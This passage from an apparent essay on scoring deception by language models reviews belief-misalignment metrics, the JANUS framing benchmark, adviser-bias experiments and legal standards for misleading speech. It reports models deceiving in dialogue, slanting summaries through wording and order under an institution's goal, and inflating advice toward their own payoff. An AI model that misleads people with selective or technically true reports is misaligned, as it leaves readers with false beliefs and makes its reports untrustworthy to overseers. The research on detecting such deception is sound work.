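Here φ is a list of yes-or-no facts, coded 1 if true and 0 if false. The listener's beliefs about these facts are b_0 before the speaker's first message and b_n after the last of n messages. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences across all the facts. If a buyer correctly believes that a house has no garage and no basement, and after two messages wrongly believes that it has both, the score is (2 − 0)/2 = 1. A positive score means that the listener moved away from the truth, which is the opposite of what a positive belief-shift score means.

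The two scores also weigh errors differently. If a reader's probability for a true claim falls from 0.50 to 0.25, belief misalignment rises by 0.25 before division by n. It rises by the same amount if the probability falls from 0.25 to zero, but the belief-shift score would then drop to minus infinity.

Abdulhai and colleagues generated about 24,000 conversations in which one language model had something to gain from another's beliefs. A seller tried to get a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advised a patient on how to have more energy, and a charity worker asked for part of a $2 bonus. In the fourth task, two agents bargained over books, hats and balls. Twenty people rated 60 of the conversations for deception on a five-point scale, and the researchers compared their ratings with five automatic measures:

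| Measure | What it records | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Deception count | Share of messages that a judge model calls deceptive | 0.67 |
| Deception rating | The judge's average rating of the messages, from 1 to 5 | 0.58 |
| Falsehood count | Share of messages that the judge considers false | 0.61 |
| Deceptive regret | Average size of the listener's belief changes, in either direction | 0.74 |
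| Belief misalignment | Change in the listener's distance from the truth, per message | 0.79 |

The two measures that track a listener's beliefs performed better than the three that judge individual messages. The judge in those three knows the true facts, so no message can mislead it, and it has to infer how someone else would interpret the words. The result is some evidence for modelling a listener explicitly, but weaker evidence that belief misalignment is better than its rivals. With 60 independent conversations, belief misalignment's correlation of 0.79 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.67 to 0.87. Deceptive regret's correlation of 0.74 falls within that interval, even though the measure treats a listener who has learned the truth exactly like one who has been misled.

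The human ratings don't show whether the measured beliefs were right, either, because raters reported how deceptive a conversation seemed, not what they would have believed in the buyer's place. A measure could agree well with these ratings and still misidentify which facts the buyer got wrong.

Abdulhai and colleagues report that language models deceive in about 26% of dialogue turns even without instructions to do so. This figure, the best known from their work, matches the average deception count over the four tasks, so it depends on how the judge rates individual messages, not on belief misalignment.

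### What the training result means

In the house task, Abdulhai and colleagues then trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to keep belief misalignment low. Their best method, a form of reinforcement learning, produced a score of 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version of the same model, a reported reduction of 77.6%. Success at the seller's own task fell from 0.53 to 0.40. A simpler method, training on a filtered set of conversations, produced a misalignment score of 0.25 and task success of 0.52.

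These scores are hard to interpret because the researchers rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. Before rescaling, house scores mostly ran from −1 to 0.5. If the rescaling is linear between those limits, a conversation that left the buyer's beliefs exactly as accurate as before would score about 0.67, and the house average of 0.42 would mean that buyers usually ended up closer to the truth. If the scale instead used the measure's theoretical limits, the neutral point would be 0.5, still above the average. A rescaled score of 0.42 therefore doesn't show that a model misled anyone, and a percentage reduction depends on where the scale begins.

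The results can't show whether the trained model became more informative or stopped lying, and they can't show that a different reader would have benefited, because the same method of estimating beliefs was used for both the training signal and the test.

Another result raises doubts about the measure itself. Abdulhai and colleagues also ran the house task with instructions to lie or to be honest. Five of the eight models scored worse when told to be honest than when told to lie. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 0.75 under the honest instruction and 0.47 under the instruction to lie. The researchers suggest that the models may have overcorrected, but it is at least as likely that something other than deception affected the score. In the nutrition task, only three of the eight models scored worse under the honest instruction.

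### Two listeners in one paper

Abdulhai and colleagues define a naive listener in their formal model but measure beliefs in another way. The naive listener takes each statement about a fact to be true with probability 1 − ε, where ε is small, and learns nothing about facts the speaker leaves out.

The naive listener is L0 with a little doubt added. Suppose a buyer thinks the probability of a garage is 1/2, the seller falsely claims that there is one, and ε is 0.05. The buyer's probability that there is no garage falls to 0.05, so the belief-shift score is −2.30, whereas L0 would give minus infinity. For omissions and partial lists, the naive listener behaves like L0.

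For the reported scores, the researchers asked a language model to guess the listener's beliefs after each message. The procedure does not fix how literally the model reads, so its guesses can differ greatly from the naive listener's beliefs. In one example, a customer wants a laptop with a touchscreen, and the sales agent praises its "vibrant, responsive panel" without saying whether it has one. The naive listener learns nothing about a touchscreen from this, but the model guesses that the customer now believes the laptop has one. The agent's reply resembles Bronston's answer about the company account, and in this case the model's guess is probably closer to what a real customer would believe.

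The measured beliefs also change in ways that neither a literal nor a pragmatic reading explains. Abdulhai and colleagues list them for three conversations:

- A seller truthfully tells a buyer that a house is big, has no garage and is in a quiet neighbourhood. The buyer stops believing in a backyard, which nobody has mentioned. L1 might infer this from a seller who volunteers one attraction and leaves out another. After the next message, about the basement and the backyard, the buyer also stops believing that the neighbourhood is quiet, although nobody has contradicted the seller.
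- A patient starts with correct beliefs about five ways to boost energy but wants to try only one of them, eating more protein. After a message about protein alone, three of her true beliefs disappear. The researchers blame the final score on a hedged remark about carbohydrates, but her belief about carbohydrates changed three messages before that remark.
- A charity worker avoids mentioning that the charity hasn't yet helped 100 children. The researchers say that this omission led the donor to believe that it had. In the listed beliefs, the donor thinks so from the start. The positive score comes from the last update, when the donor starts to believe in high administrative costs and stops believing in the community kitchen that the worker has described throughout.

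In the first two cases, the language model may have confused what the listener wanted with what the listener believed. The buyer had just said that she didn't want a quiet neighbourhood, and the patient's beliefs after the first message are identical to her list of preferences. Three examples are too few to tell how often this happened, but the researchers chose these conversations to show belief misalignment working better than rival measures, so the errors are worth taking seriously.

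In the charity case, neither belief misalignment nor the belief-shift score changes if the donor already believes something false and the worker leaves that belief alone. Yet some philosophers count letting a false belief continue as deception. To capture it, a scorer would need to compare the donor's beliefs with those a candid answer would have produced.

Two features of the procedure probably made these problems worse. Abdulhai and colleagues asked for each belief as a whole number, which cannot represent a buyer who merely suspects that there is a garage. They also say in one place that the beliefs came from a separate language model, and in another that they came from the judge that was given the true facts. If the model that estimated the buyer's beliefs was given the true facts, its estimates may lean towards them and make a misleading seller look better. The senders in Oey and colleagues'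 marble study made the same kind of error when they judged what a receiver believed.

### Comparing two accounts of the same facts

A scorer can avoid estimating beliefs by comparing what a system writes with and without a reason to mislead. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) introduces 160 scenarios, each about a decision, such as a family's choice of health plan. Each scenario has six facts, three that favour what an institution wants and three that count against it. A language model summarises the same facts, in the same order, under two instructions. One is neutral, and the other gives the model a role and a goal, such as an enrolment specialist whose program wants more families to sign up.

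The benchmark records how the summary changes on five dimensions. The averages below cover 12 language models and settings:

| Dimension | What counts as distortion under the goal | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Including more of the favourable facts than of the adverse ones | 0.006 |
| Emphasis | Spending more words on the favourable facts | 0.056 |
| Ordering | Putting favourable facts before adverse ones | 0.106 |
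| Specificity | Dropping numbers | 0.016 |
| Framing | Wording the facts in a way that suits the goal | 0.202 |

Models rarely left facts out. When given the goal, they included 98.5% of the adverse facts, compared with 99.6% under the neutral instruction. The distortion was mostly in the wording and the order. For example, a plan's annual limit of $8,900 on a family's costs became "just $8,900".

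Neither L0 nor the basic L1 would register most of this. The word "just" and the order of two facts don't change the states in which the text is true. Bergen and colleagues' proof implies that a deeper reader would not help either. But people do react to order and tone, according to the psychological research behind Giannouris and colleagues' dimensions. A score based on either reader would miss the two largest effects that Giannouris and colleagues found.

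The design also varies only the instruction, so any systematic change comes from the role and the goal, whereas a belief-shift score doesn't show why a text misled someone. It needs no prior and no α. The neutral summary partly replaces the list of alternatives, since it shows what the same model could have written.

A drawback is that the result depends on the neutral summary. If a system answers "some batches failed" under both instructions, the change is zero on every dimension, even though the answer misleads the manager. The neutral summary may also be slanted. For the health plan, it described the $8,900 limit as high and the family's share of costs as unpredictable, so a shift away from that wording might have moved some readers closer to the truth.

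The scores also don't measure how much a text changes readers' beliefs. An ordering change of 0.106 means that favourable facts came first in about 11 more of every 100 pairs, but it doesn't show how many families would choose a different plan.

Even in this design, the scores depend on a reader. To score the framing, Giannouris and colleagues gave each sentence, with the original fact and the institution's goal, to a small language model, Qwen3-8B, which decided whether the wording favoured the goal. When they rescored the summaries by two of the models with a larger judge, Llama-3.1-70B, the effect had the same direction but was larger. The average framing change rose from 0.185 to 0.294 for one model and from 0.234 to 0.315 for the other.

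They also had two annotators compare 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which was which. Both saw all six facts and chose the summary, if any, that gave a more favourable impression than the evidence justified. The annotators picked the goal-directed summary in 56% of their judgements on the 25 pairs with the highest distortion scores, and in 14% on the 25 with the lowest. High scores therefore correlate with what people consider misleading, but as with belief misalignment, the annotators knew the facts and could only imagine the effect on somebody who didn't.

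### A receiver who knows the sender's habits

The benchmark in *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Amiri-Margavi and colleagues, 2026) takes its reader from an economic model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, and this reader is neither L0 nor L1. In the model, an adviser sees a number between 0 and 1 and sends a receiver a message about it. The receiver wants to choose that exact number, but the adviser wants the receiver to choose a number higher by a fixed amount, the bias. In theory, the adviser can credibly convey only which of a few intervals the number falls in. A larger bias allows fewer intervals, with seven at a bias of 0.01 and two at 0.12.

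Hasani Balyani and colleagues collected 12,000 messages from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B acting as advisers. They measured how much each set of messages revealed on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). At a bias of 0.12, theory predicts a score of at most 0.18, but the messages scored 0.78. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff or to be honest made little difference.

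But the messages were also inflated. Nearly all contained a number, and that number was close to the true value plus the bias. At a bias of 0.12, a true value of 0.20 becomes a report of about 0.31 on average. A reader who takes the report as the true value overestimates it by about 0.11, and a lie detector should flag the report if the model knows the real figure.

The benchmark counts such a report as informative because its receiver is a statistical decoder. For each combination of model, bias and instruction, the researchers took 200 messages with their true values, fitted the decoder on four fifths of them and applied it to the rest. A decoder fitted to inflated messages subtracts the inflation and recovers a value of about 0.20. Zaslavsky and colleagues proved that this listener is the best one for any fixed speaker.

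With such a receiver, an evasive habit can look like full disclosure. Suppose the factory's system gives an exact count when only some batches fail but says "some batches failed" when all of them do. A decoder that knows this habit reads the sentence and gives "all failed" a probability of 1. With a prior of 1/3, the sentence scores +1.10 under this decoder and −0.29 under a trusting L1. Few managers have 160 earlier reports paired with the true results, and those who do may not notice the pattern.

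Hasani Balyani and colleagues are clear about this. They describe the decoder as an idealised receiver, and note that the scores don't necessarily reflect what any human would believe. They also tried different decoders on the same messages:

| Receiver | Average informativeness across the four biases |
|---|---|
| Takes the number in the message as the value | 0.70 |
| Fitted to the numbers, with a fallback for messages in words | 0.86 |
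| Fitted to a general numerical summary of the text's meaning | 0.30 |
| Theoretical maximum for a strategic adviser | 0.32 |

The receiver that uses a general summary of meaning makes the advisers look nearly uninformative, because the summary is poor at distinguishing one decimal number from another. Hasani Balyani and colleagues reject this receiver because it also fails when there is no bias and the messages are accurate. Every automatic reader should have to pass that check, but it can't show whether people subtract the inflation. The receiver that takes the number at face value scores 0.70 because the scale measures how much the reports reveal about the true values, and a steady overstatement reduces that only a little.

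### At what level does a language model read?

Belief misalignment and the framing score in JANUS both use a language model as a stand-in reader. If the model infers "not all" from "some", that isn't enough to show that it reads like L1. It could have learned the inference from thousands of texts and give the same answer without computing, as L1 does, when a speaker would say the sentence.

In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models reason about the speaker in this way. They used sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which the philosopher G. E. Moore made famous. Both halves can be true together, so a literal reader would find nothing wrong. But nobody can sensibly assert the whole sentence, because asserting the first half presents the speaker as believing it. Noticing the oddity therefore requires some grasp of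 what speakers do when they assert something.

Like people, the 12 models mostly accepted Moorean sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than plain contradictions. When a fictional speaker read the first half of a Moorean sentence aloud from a worksheet, acceptance rose by an average of 40 percentage points, or by 53 when the models reasoned in writing before answering.

Zheng and colleagues then tested each model as both a speaker and a listener. They described 12 situations that Robin might be in, such as having no evidence about the weather or misspeaking when tired. In the speaker task, the model rated how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences in each situation. In the listener task, it was given a sentence and rated how likely each situation was. If the model reads like L1, then as a listener it should consider exactly those situations in which it would say the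 sentence as a speaker.

This didn't hold for most models. Three of the 12 matched in every situation when they answered directly, and only one did when it reasoned in writing first. The usual error was to consider situations that the model's own speaker had ruled out. Across the four model families, this happened in 2% to 34% of the ruled-out situations when models answered directly and in 27% to 58% when they reasoned first.

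For example, suppose Robin has engineering evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but can't bring herself to believe it. As speakers, most of the models would have her say that it isn't safe, and would never have her say "It is safe, but I don't believe that". As listeners, they recognized that someone in her situation might say that sentence. The reason may be that the models were following a rule about such sentences, which they often applied in their written reasoning. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their reasoning texts.

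A reader that relies on remembered rules may do well with "some", the textbook example of an implicature, and badly with an unfamiliar partial list. Zheng and colleagues tested neither case, so this remains a prediction. They cite 2023 comparisons by Jennifer Hu, Laura Ruis and others in which language models showed some competence with implicature, but those models are several generations old.

The mismatch between speaker and listener also doesn't prove that language models read less like people. People showed a similar mismatch in Franke and Degen's reference game, where most speakers behaved like S1 but few listeners behaved like L1. Zheng and colleagues collected no human ratings for their 12 situations, so nobody knows whether people would have matched better.

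The study shows that researchers need to specify more than that they used a language model as the reader. The agreement between speaker and listener varied with the model, and changed again when the same model reasoned before answering. Two laboratories could give the same text to the same model and measure different beliefs because only one had turned reasoning on.

### Calibrating a model reader against people

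A language model can be a useful reference reader without reasoning like L1, as long as its beliefs after reading a text match those of the people the text is for. None of the validations described so far tests this, because their human participants could see the facts when they judged deceptiveness.

The human data could come from an experiment like the one with the factory's production line, which compares people who have read the text with people who haven't, when neither group otherwise knows the facts. This takes more participants than the existing studies used. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.3, measuring the effect of one text on one claim to within 0.05 requires about 280 people in each group. Telling participants that an AI system wrote the text also matters, because Mayn's listeners interpreted messages more literally when they believed ChatGPT had sent them.

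The language model should answer the same questions as probabilities, without access to the true facts. Its changes in belief should then be compared with people's, as well as its final beliefs. Suppose that people's prior beliefs about a set of claims are spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9, and that each text moves a belief up or down by 0.1 at random. A model that shared people's priors and ignored every text would be useless for scoring, but its final beliefs would still have a correlation above 0.9 with theirs.

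The set of texts needs pairs that use the same words in different circumstances. In the classroom example, L1 infers less from "some" if the speaker may not have seen the results than if the speaker certainly has. A model that had only memorised "some means not all" would give the same answer both times. Other pairs could vary what the reader wants to know, or whether a report of this kind would normally mention a contaminated batch. Zheng and colleagues used this method when they kept the Moorean sentence fixed and changed whether Robin was asserting it or reading it aloud.

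People draw pragmatic inferences far more readily from certain words than from others, so a model that matches people's inferences from the word "some" may still fail to match them for a partial list or a silence. Evaluators would therefore need to reserve whole categories of text for the final test, and to repeat the test for each new model version, prompt or reasoning setting.

The model should reproduce the spread of people's beliefs as well as the average, because the average can hide the fact that an answer informed some readers and misled others. Evaluators could have the model predict how many readers would hold each belief, then score the text separately for each group.

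## Which reader should a score use?

An evaluator could use a language model that matches people's beliefs after reading to estimate how many managers would take "some batches failed" to mean that others passed. The evaluator would still have to decide how many such managers make the answer misleading, and whether a careless reading should count at all. The main candidates for the reference reader are the literal listener (L0), the pragmatic listener (L1), the measured mix of people who read the text, and the group the text misleads most easily. Judges and regulators have faced a similar choice for decades, and in the United States they have chosen differently for witnesses and advertisers.

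### The case for each reader

L0's verdicts are easy to check and predict. Anyone with the factory's results can confirm that "some batches failed" is true, without choosing an α or a list of alternatives. A writer can make the same check before sending the report, and nobody can penalise her later for a conclusion she didn't foresee. This matters most when a bad verdict has serious consequences. But L0 never lowers the score of a true sentence when it scores the full state, so the argument supports a plain truth check, which needs no model of a reader.

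L1 suits a text whose readers need to draw conclusions from what it leaves out. If a report on twenty batches says that batches 4 and 9 failed, the manager should be able to conclude that the other eighteen passed, without a sentence about each. She can rely on this only if writers are held responsible when such conclusions are false. An L1 with published settings also gives every evaluator the same verdict, while two surveys may give different ones.

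Of the candidates, only the measured mix describes people. Whether a report misled its readers depends on what they came to believe, and the formulas only approximate that. But the mix's verdict changes with the audience. The same sentence could pass among engineers and fail among new customers, and a writer may not know in advance who will read it.

Scoring a text by its most easily misled group of readers protects people whose misunderstandings would barely change an average score. A patient who misunderstands a dosage is not helped by the fact that most other patients understood it. An AI system may also give similar answers to a million people, and if 2% of them draw a false conclusion, 20,000 people are misled. But some readers will misunderstand almost any text, so no writer can fully satisfy this standard.

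### Bronston and the law of perjury

In the Bronston case, the US Supreme Court recognised what a listener would infer from the speaker's answer but declined to hold him responsible for that inference. Samuel Bronston owned a film company that got into trouble with its creditors, and a lawyer questioned him under oath about Swiss bank accounts. Bronston had kept a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years and written checks on it for more than $180,000, but when the lawyer asked about his past accounts, he mentioned only the company's. A divided appeals court had upheld his perjury conviction, reasoning that he had deliberately given half of the truth instead of the answer the question called for.

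Chief Justice Burger, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court in 1973, accepted that the answer implied there had never been a personal account, and that someone in casual conversation might reasonably draw that conclusion. In a footnote he set out how the questioner might have reasoned. Competent witnesses don't usually answer with irrelevancies, so the remark about the company must bear on the question, which it does only as an unspoken denial. The basic L1 can't represent this kind of inference from relevance. Burger nevertheless held that the perjury statute, which applies to a witness who states something he doesn't believe, does not cover a true statement that implies something false.

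Most of Burger's reasons concern courtroom testimony. He pointed out that the lawyer can press for a clear reply, that honest witnesses under pressure also give answers that miss the question, and that a jury would have to guess which witnesses meant to mislead. Fear of prosecution might also discourage people from testifying. Burger did not argue that the answer was harmless or that most listeners would have taken it literally.

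Even the perjury standard isn't purely literal. The trial judge had given the jury the example of someone who entered a store 50 times in one day but answered "five" when asked how many times. If "five" means "at least five", the answer is true for L0. Burger thought it very doubtful that such an answer is even technically true, because an answer's truth has to be judged in relation to the question. By the same reasoning, the system's answer "some" might not pass as true if the factory manager asked exactly how many batches had failed, though it probably would if she asked how the tests went.

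### Advertising and the reasonable consumer

The Federal Trade Commission, the US agency that polices advertising, holds sellers to what their words imply. In its *Policy Statement on Deception*, the FTC (1983) says it will find deception if a claim, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances, on a point likely to affect their choices. It doesn't have to show that anyone was deceived.

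The FTC had to decide what to do when readers disagree, a question that also arises in scoring a text. If an advertisement conveys two meanings to reasonable consumers and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one, even if the main message is accurate. Misleading "a significant minority of reasonable consumers" is enough. Under this rule, "some batches failed" would be misleading if a significant minority of managers wrongly concluded that others passed, even if the rest took it literally.

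The FTC disregards some interpretations. It quotes its own 1963 remark that a few people may believe all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, and that a seller isn't liable for their mistake. It also generally ignores obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously. This exempts hyperbole, which a score based on either L0 or the basic L1 would penalize. However, the FTC presumes an interpretation is reasonable if the seller intended it.

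Omissions raise the same difficulty for the FTC as silence does for L1, and the agency sometimes requires evidence of what buyers expected. It has held that a seller who prices a nearly new used car close to the list price may mislead buyers by not mentioning certain kinds of earlier use, because some buyers will assume there was none. But it dismissed a complaint about unmarked craft products sold in Alaska, because nobody had shown that buyers assumed native Alaskans had made them by hand.

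The standard reader changes with the audience. When a company markets a cure to terminally ill people, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would respond. It judges an advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know. It also considers the whole advertisement. Accurate text may not correct a false headline, since reasonable consumers may look no further, and fine print often fails to correct a misleading claim. The FTC (2016) still applied the 1983 test and included an advertisement's format in the "net impression" it assessed. A scorer following this approach would need a reader that responds to order and emphasis, which neither L0 nor the basic L1 does.

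Earlier US law came closer to protecting the most easily misled reader. A textbook chapter, *Chapter 24 Unfair Trade Practices and the Federal Trade Commission*, quotes an appeals court's view that the law protects a public that includes "the ignorant, the unthinking, and the credulous". Before 1983, a claim counted as deceptive if it had the capacity to deceive. Critics feared that the new wording in the 1983 statement would make deception harder to prove, and two commissioners dissented from it. But the Danish pastry remark shows that the older approach had limits too.

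European Union law combines an average reader with special protection for vulnerable groups. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 treats even factually correct information as misleading if its presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer, whom it describes as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Some practices are likely to distort the choices only of a clearly identifiable group that is vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity. If the trader could have foreseen this, the directive uses an average member of that group as the reference instead. Its preamble adds that the average consumer test isn't statistical, so national courts and authorities have to judge the typical reaction for themselves.

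### How many misled readers are enough?

American companies can also sue competitors for false advertising under the federal Lanham Act, and judges in these cases have discussed percentages. In *Novartis Consumer Health, Inc. v. Johnson & Johnson-Merck Consumer Pharmaceuticals Co*, Judge Ambro (2002) considered an antacid sold as Mylanta Night Time Strength. The relief from an antacid wears off within an hour. Novartis, which made a competing product, argued that the name and label led people to expect relief all night.

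Novartis relied on a survey of 432 people. About 30% of those who looked at the Night Time product said that it offered relief all night, compared with fewer than 5% of the control group, who looked at an ordinary Mylanta product. The court subtracted the control group's rate and attributed the message to the Night Time product in 25% of cases. Of the people who reported the message, 60% referred to the name, so Ambro reasoned that the name alone had misled at least 15%. He considered that enough to show a tendency to deceive a substantial part of the audience, and the court upheld a preliminary order against the name. Other judges had accepted or suggested figures between 20% and 34%, and Ambro cited one appeals decision to support a figure as low as 7.5%.

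The percentage depended heavily on the questions. When interviewers asked specifically what the name communicated, fewer than 5% mentioned relief all night. Johnson & Johnson-Merck also complained that people hadn't mentioned how long relief lasts until the interviewer raised the subject. Ambro accepted the question because it didn't suggest any particular duration. With a measured reader and a 15% threshold, this name could pass or fail depending on which answers one counts. The survey also asked what the label communicated, whereas a belief-shift score requires data on what people believed about the product.

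Ambro didn't require a survey if the advertisement was literally false, or if the false message was so unavoidable that the audience would recognise it as readily as an explicit statement. One of his examples was an advertisement by the food processor maker Robot-Coupe with the score "Robot-Coupe: 21, Cuisinart: 0". It said that all 21 of France's three-star restaurants had chosen the same professional model. Even if the count was right, the advertisement implied that the restaurants had rejected Cuisinart's professional model, and Cuisinart didn't make one. A New York court ordered Robot-Coupe to stop using the advertisement.

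"Some batches failed" probably wouldn't qualify as unavoidable in this sense. In the experiments with sentences about elephants, 34% to 76% of answers rejected the literal reading, so a court that followed Ambro would want a survey of managers. But the same appeals court later held that judges need not consider a survey if a label, taken as a whole, leaves a reasonable consumer no room for misunderstanding (Kelley Drye, *Third Circuit Indicates Judicial Disenchantment with Consumer Survey Evidence*, 2011).

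### Is an AI system more like a witness or an advertiser?

Burger explained in another footnote why the law treats fraud differently from perjury. Someone who commits fraud selects and arranges the statements that create the false impression. When a witness is questioned, the lawyer and the presiding officer largely control what information emerges. An advertiser is in the same position as someone committing fraud, since consumers reading a label can't question the advertiser, and many only glance at the label.

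The penalties also differ. Perjury carried up to five years in prison, while the order against Mylanta stopped the use of a product name. When the penalty is prison, a legal system can reasonably miss more deceptions in order to convict fewer innocent people. A low score is a much smaller penalty, so the case for copying the perjury standard is weaker.

Like an advertiser, an AI system that summarises test results for a manager chooses which facts to include and how to put them, and Burger thought this feature decisive. The manager can ask a follow-up question, but only if something prompts her to. Burger relied on Bronston's reply visibly failing to answer the question. He contrasted it with "five times", which does answer the question and contains nothing to alert the questioner. "Some batches failed" also answers the question without alerting the questioner, so Burger's defence of the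 literal standard doesn't extend easily to it.

The perjury standard fits better when a safety investigator questions an AI system at length and can check its logs. The investigator expects evasion and can keep narrowing a question until the system can only answer truthfully or lie. A score that catches only false statements might then be enough, provided the investigator presses every incomplete answer.

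### Who answers for an inference?

The case for L0 rests on the moral view that speakers are responsible for what they say and hearers for what they infer. Berstler, in *What's the Good of Language?*, traces this view to a Kantian tradition and quotes several of its defenders, including Elizabeth Fricker, who holds that a speaker gives her word only for what she states and that any further conclusion is up to the hearer. Berstler agrees that lying is worse than misleading but rejects this explanation of why.

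In Berstler's example, Judith finds her brother Quentin's cake disgusting and tells him it is the best dessert she has had all week. The only other dessert she had that week was burnt. Quentin correctly works out that she means her remark as a compliment. His mistake is to trust her, which is the same mistake the victim of a lie makes. Quentin has to do more work than the victim of a lie to understand the message, but that doesn't matter. If you hide a false message in a word search, you have still sent a false message, even though your partner needs more effort to find it.

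Berstler explains the difference using David Lewis's view that language rests on a convention that people assert a sentence only if they believe what it means. Everyone benefits because most people follow the convention. A liar benefits without contributing, like someone who eats the snacks at a weekly department tea but never brings any. Judith's remark breaks no such convention, because her sentence has no regular link to praise for the cake and could have been an insult in a different situation. She has deceived Quentin, which is usually wrong, but she hasn't also been unfair to everyone who speaks the language.

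If Berstler is right, both readers' scores are worth recording, because a false statement involves an extra wrong that a truth check can identify, while L1's score can reflect the deception that lies and misleading truths share. "Some" is harder to place because Berstler's main argument covers only implicatures that depend on the particular situation, and some linguists think "some" regularly conveys "not all". If that regularity is a convention, writing "some batches failed" when all of them did might be unfair in much the same way as a lie.

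Berstler's defence of the hearer also depends on the speaker's intent. Suppose Pam puts up warning signs around a dangerous building site, and Gertrude ignores them and breaks her leg. Gertrude's own responsibility seems to clear Pam, unless Pam put up the signs because she knew they would lure Gertrude in. A negative L1 score can't distinguish between these two kinds of case.

Leth (2022), in *Lying and Misleading in Context*, sees no good reason to distinguish lying from misleading. Even a plain assertion leaves the hearer to work out whom "she" refers to and whether the speaker is serious. If speakers answered only for what they made explicit, they could escape responsibility for nearly anything by claiming they had meant someone else or were joking. Leth therefore holds speakers responsible for conclusions that hearers have good reason to draw. In one of Leth's examples, taken from a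 real job interview, the employer asked a woman with small children how she would manage the long hours. She answered, "I have a mother." Her mother never helped with the children, and Leth considers the answer a lie.

This standard concerns what hearers are entitled to infer, so it is closer to the FTC's reasonable consumer than to a survey of actual readers. Someone must also judge which inferences are justified, much as someone must choose the alternatives for L1. Leth and Berstler disagree about whether deceiving without false statements is less bad than lying, but neither accepts that a speaker is excused because the hearer drew the inference. Their arguments undercut much of the moral case for L0 but don't affect its practical advantages.

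### Do people call a false implicature a lie?

Experiments disagree on whether people count false implicatures as lies. Weissman and Terkourafi concluded from participants' ratings that people tend to go by literal meaning, though they warned against saying that false implicatures are never lies. Franke and colleagues report that, in that study, the false implicatures of "some" and similar words were rated as neither lies nor non-lies. Two earlier experiments by other researchers also produced average ratings near the middle of the scale.

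Reins and Wiegmann reached a different result in 2021. According to the passage Leth quotes, their participants counted all false implicatures of the regular kind as lies, and most of those that depended on the situation. They even counted deceptive actions without words.

Leth points out that the short scenarios in such experiments leave out conversational details that might decide the matter, and that participants have to rate an answer on a scale from truth-telling to lying without being able to call it misleading. Someone who considers "some batches failed" misleading but not a lie has no obvious place on that scale, so a middle rating may express a firm opinion rather than doubt. Leth also thinks people's habits can't show whether the distinction is justified.

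These results matter more for how an evaluator labels a negative L1 score than for which reader the evaluator chooses. Many people would dispute the label "lie", but the choice of reader depends on what people believe after reading.

### What developers ask of their models

Two AI developers have published rules that require more than literal truth. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, released in January 2026, rules out both lies and false impressions that a model deliberately creates with technically true statements or selective framing. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the assistant should not mislead users, whether by intentional untruths or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding.

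An evaluator can't test compliance with either rule by using L0 alone, since both rules cover true statements. But the rules concern what a model does deliberately, and unlike the FTC's standard, they don't specify whose impression counts or how many people must share it. "Some batches failed" would violate them if the model chose "some" to hide how many failed, but it is less clear whether using "some" out of habit would.

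### Scoring a mixed audience

Suppose a share q of managers read "some batches failed" as L1 does and the rest read it as L0 does. With equal priors and α = 1, L0 readers give "all failed" a probability of 1/2 and L1 readers give it 1/4. The average probability is:

q · 1/4 + (1 − q) · 1/2 = 1/2 − q/4

This falls below the prior of 1/3 when q exceeds 2/3. The average belief-shift score is:

q · log(3/4) + (1 − q) · log(3/2) = 0.405 − 0.693q

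It becomes negative when q exceeds about 0.585, the same threshold of about 58% that applied to the elephant experiments.

| Share of L1 readers (q) | Average probability of "all failed" | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | +0.41 |
| 0.15 | 0.46 | +0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.38 | +0.06 |
| 0.60 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.31 | −0.11 |
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.29 |

At q = 0.60, managers on average give the truth a higher probability than before, yet their average score is slightly negative. The two averages conflict over a wider range of q at higher values of α. At α = 3, L1 readers give "all failed" a probability of only 1/10. The average score then turns negative when L1 readers make up 25% of the group, while the average probability falls below the prior only when they make up 42%. As α rises further, the first threshold approaches zero, so a few very confident readers can make the average score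 negative. The second threshold never drops below 1/3.

Neither average shows what the managers will do. Suppose each manager holds back a shipment if she thinks there is more than a 30% chance that every batch failed. With a prior of 1/3, they would all have held it back before reading the report. After reading it, the L0 readers still hold it back, but the L1 readers ship it. At q = 0.50 the average score is positive, even though the report leads half of the managers to ship a product that failed every test.

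An audience with 15% L1 readers gives the sentence an average score of +0.30, although Ambro found 15% enough to treat an advertisement as misleading. The law doesn't let consumers who understood an advertisement offset those it misled. Courts also count people rather than degrees of belief, so applying their threshold to a score requires deciding which readers count as misled. For example, someone has to classify an L1 reader at α = 1, who still thinks there is a one-in-four chance that everything failed.

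Reporting the levels separately avoids the averaging. An evaluator would publish +0.41 for L0 and −0.29 for L1, along with any estimate of how many people read each way. People can then see that the verdict depends on the implicature and apply thresholds that suit their own use of the text. But the two scores may rank a pair of texts in opposite orders, so anyone who has to choose one text or train a model still needs a rule for combining the scores.

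Taking the lowest score across readers is the simplest cautious rule. It gives "some batches failed" −0.29 whether L1 readers make up 90% of the audience or 1%. But if the evaluator includes deeper readers, the lowest score depends on the deepest level she includes, since L10 gives −1.99. If she includes L0, the rule gives minus infinity to "I've told you a million times", which misleads nobody.

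A more workable version would take the lowest score only among groups that make up a minimum measured share of the audience, such as 15%. Hyperbole would then pass if almost nobody took it literally, and "some batches failed" would fail if enough managers drew the false conclusion. This is close to the FTC's rule about a significant minority. But the share is difficult to measure. In the Mylanta survey, it depended on how interviewers asked the questions and which answers the court counted.

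### What training would reward

The choice of reader matters more if developers train models on the score. The argument below about L0 and L1 is based on the formulas, not on training experiments.

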